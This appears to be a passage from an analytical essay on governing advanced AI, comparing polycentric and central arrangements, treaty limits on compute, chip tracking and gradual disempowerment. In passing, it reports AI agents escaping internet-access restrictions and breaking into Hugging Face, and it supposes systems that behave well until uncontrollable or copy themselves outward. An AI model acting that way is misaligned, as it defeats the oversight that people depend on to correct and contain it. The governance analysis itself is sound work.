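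After that summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement mentioned this agreement. The understanding may still influence both armies, but if one side accuses the other of breaking it, neither will have a text to consult.

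The missing definitions have practical consequences. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares AI incidents with nuclear accidents, which the IAEA rates on a standard scale so that officials in different countries can understand a report at once. AI harms are harder to classify, since a hacking incident might disable the safety controls of a biology laboratory. Mengesha expects that in a crisis, the people who need to talk would be doing so for the first time, or without knowing how the others make decisions. Valencia's water court met every week, so its members knew the procedure long before a severe drought.

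### The right to organise, and layers that hardly connect

Governments give developers considerable freedom to organise. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, may allow the industry to set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could come to resemble INPO, especially if a regulator with the power to stop unsafe work backed it.

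An agreement to slow down is legally more difficult. Competition law is meant to stop companies from cooperating at their customers' expense, and a joint limit on new models could look like a cartel agreeing to sell less. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* raised this tension in 2019. The tension is still relevant because Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. His concern is reasonable, since established developers would profit from rules that only they could afford to follow. But developers may avoid a useful agreement if they do not know whether it is lawful.

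American states have a weaker right to organise than the companies do. Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department created a task force in January 2026. A new task force is now taking over its work. The administration argues that 50 sets of rules would burden developers. If it defeated the state laws without replacing them, it would remove some of the few binding duties that American developers have.

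The layers of AI governance rarely work together. The EU is the main exception, since the Commission supervises general-purpose models while national authorities enforce most of the rules on other AI systems. Elsewhere, each body tends to examine one company or one model at a time. Mehta compares this with banking before the 2008 crisis, when regulators checked individual banks but missed dangers building up across all of them. A method that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on similar models from other companies, and it could spread before any company finished its own review.

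### What the pauses of 2026 showed about restraint

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, the best-known promise of restraint in the industry. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

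Many of the resource users Ostrom studied also made their restraint conditional, keeping the rules as long as most others did, which rewarded their neighbours for complying. Anthropic's promise depends instead on how far ahead it is, so a rival has no assurance that its own caution will bring caution in return. One company that refuses to slow down could release Anthropic from its promise even if all the others were careful. Anthropic's earlier promise had a different weakness, since a company that stopped alone might have handed the lead to a less careful rival. Gan's model supports this concern, because in it one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

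Developers nevertheless stopped some of their work later in the year. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

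These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. They are weaker evidence of cooperation. Each company stopped after its own systems had caused trouble, decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, and had an obvious interest in fixing the fault before regulators or customers lost patience. None of the pauses required rivals to do anything, so they were more like repairs to a company's own systems than a group's agreement to limit its use of a shared resource.

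Amodei's essay called for admitting evaluators, but also for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate worldwide. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes that Altman, Google's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists called on the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Of Amodei's three steps, Anthropic could carry out only the first alone.

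The same paper uses a model of two firms to examine when such pacing could last. If either firm's AI becomes more capable than safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the arrangement the paper studies, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. When the firms are tied, both race if they are far beyond the safe level and otherwise pause.

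Two firms can therefore restrain themselves without a ruler, but their restraint may disappear when the danger is greatest. This is probably because each further step in the model adds the same danger as the one before, or less, so a firm that has already gone far has less to gain by stopping. Pacing becomes easier if the firms also count some of the harm to society as their own loss, which liability law could make them do. Real companies would also have to judge how far ahead their rivals were, which is hard because a company can keep a new model secret for months.

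The White House accord does not fill this gap. It audits safety but sets no limit on pace, so in Gan's model each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up, and the speed of the race does not change. Good audits could still make development safer at any given speed by catching faults before they cause harm.

In early December the signatories met officials to set dates for carrying out the accord. They agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. If a company misses a deadline, the others will have to decide whether to say so publicly, which is the only penalty the accord gives them.

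## Can these arrangements prevent an AI catastrophe, or only harms that build up slowly?

Public criticism might push a company to hire the auditors it promised, but it cannot undo a disaster. Whether this weak penalty is enough depends on the kind of danger. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. On the decisive route, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at every mental task) might abruptly take control. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions might weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

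### Where the main dangers fall

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. For years people have put up with convincing fakes, hacked household devices and constant surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot because they no longer trust any source of information, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack. The collapse is sudden here too, but people had years to repair the earlier damage.

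She concludes that the two kinds of risk need different institutions. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of the most advanced AI development, similar to the limits on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies, each watching its own sector and sharing what it finds, as financial regulators do. The match is plausible, but real dangers do not always fit one category.

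| Danger | How it would probably unfold | Early warning | Who could still correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of a highly capable system | Decisive | Smaller incidents, if developers notice and report them | Perhaps nobody, once the system can resist |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Decisive once the virus spreads | Possibly none before the outbreak | Health services, which could limit the deaths |
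| Erosion of institutions | Accumulative | More fraud and surveillance, less trust | Courts, voters and the press, while they still work |
| Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative, perhaps with no final shock | People earn and decide less | The same people who are losing influence |

In Kasirzadeh's story, AI-designed germs are one of the slowly growing dangers because more laboratories learn to make them each year, but releasing one could still cause a sudden global disaster. Loss of control is also hard to classify as gradual or sudden. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could still stop them and study what had happened. People could learn from a series of such incidents, but a more capable system might behave well until nobody could stop it.

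The World Internet Conference recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for harms that build up slowly. For harms that may be irreversible, it recommends that developers test models before release, set limits in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. But nobody knows where those limits should be, and the conference's own report describes the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as poorly understood. Mengesha connects this uncertainty to the laboratory groups that stopped cooperating when they did not know where a dangerous threshold lay. AI developers also disagree about how much risk is too much and cannot see what the others would do in an emergency, so each has little reason to expect the others to match its caution.

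### When people lose the power to correct mistakes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's labour, money and cooperation. In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, resign or refuse an order. If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, people lose that leverage.

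The compliance condition shows how AI could weaken a government's incentive to listen to its citizens. Suppose a government could gain 40 units by ignoring their wishes, but there is a 90 per cent chance that they would protest, which would set it back 10, and withdraw taxes, work and military service worth 90. Its expected loss is 0.9 × (10 + 90) = 90, so it listens. If AI then replaces four-fifths of what the citizens contribute, their cooperation is worth only 18. The expected loss falls to about 25, so the government gains by ignoring them.

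In this example, citizens can detect what the government is doing as well as before, but they may still be unable to do anything about it. This is why gradual disempowerment is such a hard case for polycentric governance. Ostrom's irrigators could discipline a canal official because the canal could not run without them. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil revenue as a partial precedent, since a government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to answer to them. The comparison is only suggestive, because oil states differ from others in many ways and still need people to run them.

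Competition makes this danger worse, although it usually helps polycentric systems learn. A company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that does not, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. Countries might most want to copy the one that has removed the most people from its decisions, and its economic growth would hide how much say its citizens had lost.

One institution cannot easily make up for another's failure, either. A government could tax AI companies to support everyone who had lost a job, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and of major business decisions, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they write that nobody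 has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also finds that much of the work would have to happen after AI is in use, because no single system causes the problem and no single test could catch it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The feedback loops in their accounts only make matters worse, whereas historically people have organised against technologies, argued over them and sometimes rejected them. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. In the American elections of November 2026, some politicians lost their seats because of worries about AI, which supports this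 view.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to weaken as AI spreads. The two sides disagree mainly about timing, because voters, workers and courts can correct a great deal while the economy still needs people, but much less once it doesn't. Resistance also has its own dangers, as Jedlička warns that fear of advanced AI could set off serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

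Polycentric governance handles gradual disempowerment badly, but a Leviathan might handle it no better. A world authority could help by stopping countries from undercutting one another, and Kulveit and colleagues agree that national limits will achieve little without international coordination. But a world authority that used AI to run its offices and police would need people no more than a national government that did the same.

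### Ten developers and one holdout

Sudden dangers raise a different problem, because one developer's failure can be enough to cause a global disaster. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing one, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody can yet measure the real ones.

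| Arrangement | Chance of disaster in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers, each with a 1% risk | 9.6% | 63% |
| Nine cut their risk to 0.1%, one stays at 1% | 1.9% | 17% |
| All ten cut their risk to 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| One central project with a 1% risk | 1.0% | 10% |
| One central project with a 3% risk | 3.0% | 26% |

Voluntary care by nine of the ten developers removes four-fifths of the danger without forcing anyone to do anything. But over half of the remaining risk comes from the holdout. Even if the other nine became perfectly safe, the world would still face a 1 per cent risk every year. Further effort by the careful developers soon achieves less than a modest improvement by the careless one, who is also the hardest to influence with advice or peer pressure.

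A central project would replace ten chances of disaster with one. In the table, it can be ten times as dangerous as each careful developer and still pose the same risk as all ten combined. It would also have no competitors, so it could spend longer on testing.

The central project's safety would depend on a single set of judgments, though. Suppose its safety method, if sound, keeps the yearly risk of disaster at 0.1 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the method is flawed and the true risk is 20 per cent. The average risk is then about 2.1 per cent, slightly worse than with nine careful developers and a holdout. Separate developers can also have flawed methods, and any one of them could cause the disaster. But when they use different methods, one developer's minor failure may reveal a fault in another's work. A central project would have no other developers' failures to learn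 from, so its error might go unnoticed until it caused a disaster.

The word "central" can also mislead, because a project may be central only within one country. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers an American government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. If China responded with its own project, the two would be in a race. The paper therefore recommends that the American project also fund research, at a Department of Energy laboratory, on how to verify a treaty restricting such systems. The government could then still switch from building the technology quickly to delaying it together with other countries.

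### The case for a binding limit

A holdout is the best argument for central authority, because it gains nothing from joining the others and its mistakes harm everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to deal with it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. The treaty would stop progress towards such a system until researchers knew how to make it safe, which could take decades. Its main terms are:

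- *Government.* The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit others. Each could veto any decision, and a technical body would do the daily work.
- *Training limits.* Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, much like a licensed activity. Smaller projects would need no permission.
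- *Chips.* Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access.
- *Research.* Members would ban work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblowers would receive protection and rewards. Specialised uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.
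- *Enforcement.* Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips. Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and if those failed, members could take further action to disrupt the project.

These limits would stop developers from training new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about four times the permitted amount of training. People could keep using existing models.

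Scher and colleagues give several reasons for going so far. An American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else did. Nobody can say in advance how much training makes a model dangerous, so action that waits for proof could come too late. Defences may not be ready in time, since an AI that can attack computer networks might appear before anyone has secured them. Finally, they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be far above the risks societies accept from nuclear power or anything else.

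The case for the treaty depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of researchers from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. The survey shows that concern extends beyond a few campaigners, but it records opinions about something that has never happened. The treaty will seem absurd to a reader who puts the chance at one in a million, but one who accepts 10 per cent would need very strong objections to reject it, because no arrangement that depends on goodwill can deal with a determined holdout.

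The proposed council would not be a true Leviathan, because it could coerce smaller states but not the United States or China, which would each have a veto. Each would also gather its own evidence about the other, because neither would fully trust a common inspector. The design resembles the way a few powers limit nuclear weapons, and it would have the same main weakness, which is that only the other's retaliation would stop a council member from breaking the rules.

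### Capture, error and power that lasts

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) gave an early account of the trade-off between one authority and many. They compared past international institutions on seven points.

| Consideration | What it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules |
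| Cost of taking part | One body | Poor countries struggle to keep up with hundreds of environmental agreements |
| Speed | Many bodies | Tariff talks took 8 months with 19 countries in 1947, but 91 months with 125 parties from 1986 |
| Ability to adapt | Many bodies | The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s |
| Participation or strict rules | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join |
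| Freedom to choose a forum | Either | Campaigners got a landmine ban by moving to a new forum, but rich countries also moved talks on patents to suit themselves |
| Coordination | Either | Separate trade agreements grew into a single system, but only after decades |

"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" (2020) concludes that a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". It discusses Ostrom's view that many centres can experiment and learn, and finds it unclear whether the bodies dealing with AI would organise themselves or conflict. It recommends monitoring whether those bodies contradict one another, work together and fill gaps.

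Cihon and colleagues favor dispersal partly because a system of many institutions fails only if all of them fail at once. This argument is less convincing for decisive risks, where one uncontrolled AI system could harm everyone even while some institutions are still governing AI well. They were writing about AI as a whole, including self-driving cars and privacy, and their argument holds for most of those subjects.

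Their worry about capture applies strongly to the proposed treaty. Two governments that decide which research is legal could be tempted to protect their own lead, and countries without a seat on the council could do little about it. Dispersing authority is only a partial remedy, because only rich companies and states can afford to send people to every meeting.

A mistake in a central rule also applies everywhere. Scher and colleagues call their thresholds best guesses. If 10²⁴ calculations is too high, every country permits the same dangerous training. If it is far too low, every country gives up useful technology, and none tries a looser limit that would reveal the error. The technical body could revise the figure, but either power could block the change. This is the joint-decision trap that Scharpf found in the European Community, though here there are only two members and the stakes are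 much higher.

Mistaken enforcement could be even worse. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a superintelligence built by any country outside the treaty to that of a large nuclear war. A government that believes this may attack a suspicious data centre before it knows what is inside. The draft treaty includes a way to settle disputes to avoid unnecessary action, but this would work only if inspectors resolved doubts before frightened governments acted on them.

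The last objection is that people might never be able to remove such an authority. Governments would enforce the treaty by tracking chips and monitoring researchers, and they could use the same methods against opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could give perhaps one to ten people more power than anyone has ever had. To limit abuse, they propose defining the treaty's powers narrowly and making their use transparent. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it, but if it is a century away, people would live under surveillance for a long time to avoid a distant danger.

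A treaty that halts development would keep everyone, including the council, from having the most capable systems, whereas a central project that continues development would build such a system and give it to one authority. With AI soldiers and officials, that authority would not need to worry about people refusing its orders, the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear most. Opponents of a Leviathan therefore have more reason to fear the project than the treaty.

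### Making only a few functions common

Since 2020, the debate has moved towards dividing authority by function. Kasirzadeh's own proposal combined central oversight of advanced AI development with separate bodies for everything else. The case for common, binding rules is strongest for three functions, because a gap in any of them puts the other participants at risk.

| Common function | Why separate efforts fall short | What it would need |
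|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and large training runs | A developer can move to a country that does not count | Records from chip makers and data centres, with inspections |
| Sharing alerts about incidents | A fault in one company's model may exist in others | Shared definitions and a duty to report quickly |
| Stopping a dangerous training run | The careful cannot protect themselves from the careless | Agreed triggers, and somebody able to enforce them |

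Governments, towns, courts and professions could decide most other matters for themselves, including how schools use AI, what happens to displaced workers and which decisions a person, not an AI, must make. Companies could also keep using different safety methods, which would preserve some of the protection against all of them making the same mistake.

Mehta has designed a system of alerts and safeguards modelled on bank regulation, in which an international committee in Basel sets standards and national supervisors apply them. In Mehta's version, companies and outside testers would report dangerous findings to a national coordinator, which would pass them to specialist groups. These groups would have agreed beforehand when to cut an AI system off from networks or withdraw people's access to it. Countries would use the same reporting form and recognise one another's work, so no world regulator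 would be needed.

The same design would require stronger safeguards for models that could do more damage. One of its measures multiplies a model's training computation by two scores between 0 and 1, for how independently the model acts and how many systems and people it can reach. If a model scores 0.8 for independence and 0.5 for reach, 40 per cent of its computation counts. If the company isolates it and reach falls to 0.01, less than 1 per cent counts. This rewards companies for isolating their models, but it could make a very capable model look harmless just before it escaped. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach score for such models.

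Mengesha proposes a public register where developers, governments and operators of essential services would file their emergency plans. A company might state what it would do if a model copied itself to an outside computer. The authority running the register could find gaps and conflicts between plans, and a company that didn't follow its plan could lose a bond. The register would let careful organisations work together faster, and they could start one without a treaty. It would do little about a developer that refused to file a plan or was willing to lose the bond.

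An authority with the power to stop training runs would do more about the holdout, if that power extended to it. In the example with nine careful developers, if a common authority stopped 80 per cent of the runs that would have led to disaster, the yearly risk would fall from 1.9 to about 0.4 per cent with all ten developers covered, but only to 1.2 per cent with just the nine covered. Covering the last developer therefore reduces the risk more than any improvement in how the others are supervised.

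Each government could hold this authority on its own territory and agree with the others on what triggers it. A short automatic pause followed by a quick hearing would limit the harm from false alarms, as cheap courts did in Ostrom's commons. Mehta's plan does not go that far across borders and would begin as a voluntary trial. It is modeled on the Basel banking rules, and governments adopted the current version of those after the 2008 financial crisis. Banking could recover from that crisis and reform, but a decisive AI disaster might leave nobody able to do so.

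### How long chips can serve as a control point

These plans are conceivable today because training a leading model takes thousands of chips that few firms can make, and few people know how to train one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors can watch a group of that size, as the syndics could watch a canal.

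The number of leading developers can stay small while the number able to build a dangerous model grows. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year. The table applies that rate to a model that starts at the treaty's upper limit. The last column shows how long 16 H100 chips, the most that anyone could own without inspection, would take to train the model at full speed, though in practice they would take about twice as long.

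| Years from the start | Calculations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

After a little more than four years, the training would fall below 10²² calculations and need no approval. Governments could lower the limits as methods improved, but they would eventually have to inspect ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such inspections are possible and think they would be wrong. The treaty's ban on research is meant to keep them from becoming necessary. If the ban slowed progress so that the number of calculations needed fell by a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 3, the drop below 10²² would take about seventeen years.

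Such a ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips. A secret project with thousands of chips uses a lot of electricity, but a few people looking for a better method need only common equipment. One discovery can also undo years of planning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have saved about two years of ordinary progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better methods and training spread over many distant sites could each make verification much harder. It still argues that several imperfect checks used together could be effective.

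Capable models that already exist are a further difficulty, because anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and no treaty can recall the copies. The draft limits how much people may further train older models, but that limit is hard to enforce on a computer nobody has found. If someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control who runs models as well as who trains them. Scher and colleagues propose acting before that point because controls on running models would intrude much further into ordinary life. Counting chips is therefore a way to gain several years, and perhaps longer if the research ban works.

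### Warning time, speed and the consent of great powers

Whether dispersed institutions can prevent a loss of control over AI depends largely on how much warning they get. If AI systems fail many times in ways people can contain, developers and governments can compare incidents and tighten their rules before a system becomes too capable to stop. If people cannot contain the first serious failure, somebody has to impose a limit beforehand, while the evidence is still disputed. Voluntary arrangements are bad at this because every developer can reasonably say its own model has done no harm.

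Fast AI progress favours agreements that have few members and that officials have drafted in advance. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If the computation needed for a given AI ability fell by two-thirds a year over those eleven years, it would become about 177,000 times smaller, and a limit on computation agreed at the start would be useless. Two governments could settle terms much faster than 190. Slower progress would leave time to bring in more countries and correct a badly chosen limit, and it would weaken the case for accepting a global authority that might prove permanent.

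A binding limit on the most capable systems can work only if both the United States and China consent, whether the design is central or mixed. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to one, and the summits of 2026 set up channels for talks but no limit on training. Experts in the two countries do agree on some measures. The World Internet Conference's report, written mainly by researchers in Beijing, calls for shared incident reports and ways to check whether developers keep their safety commitments, which is close to what Mehta proposes from California. But the report does not represent the Chinese government's position, and it leaves out military AI, where agreement would be hardest.

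Countries can do much more about harms that build up slowly without waiting for the United States and China. A country can require human judges, tax AI profits, protect its news media and decide which public jobs to reserve for people. If its rivals do none of this, these choices may slow its growth, and its voters will have to decide how much growth to give up while the government still needs their work and taxes.
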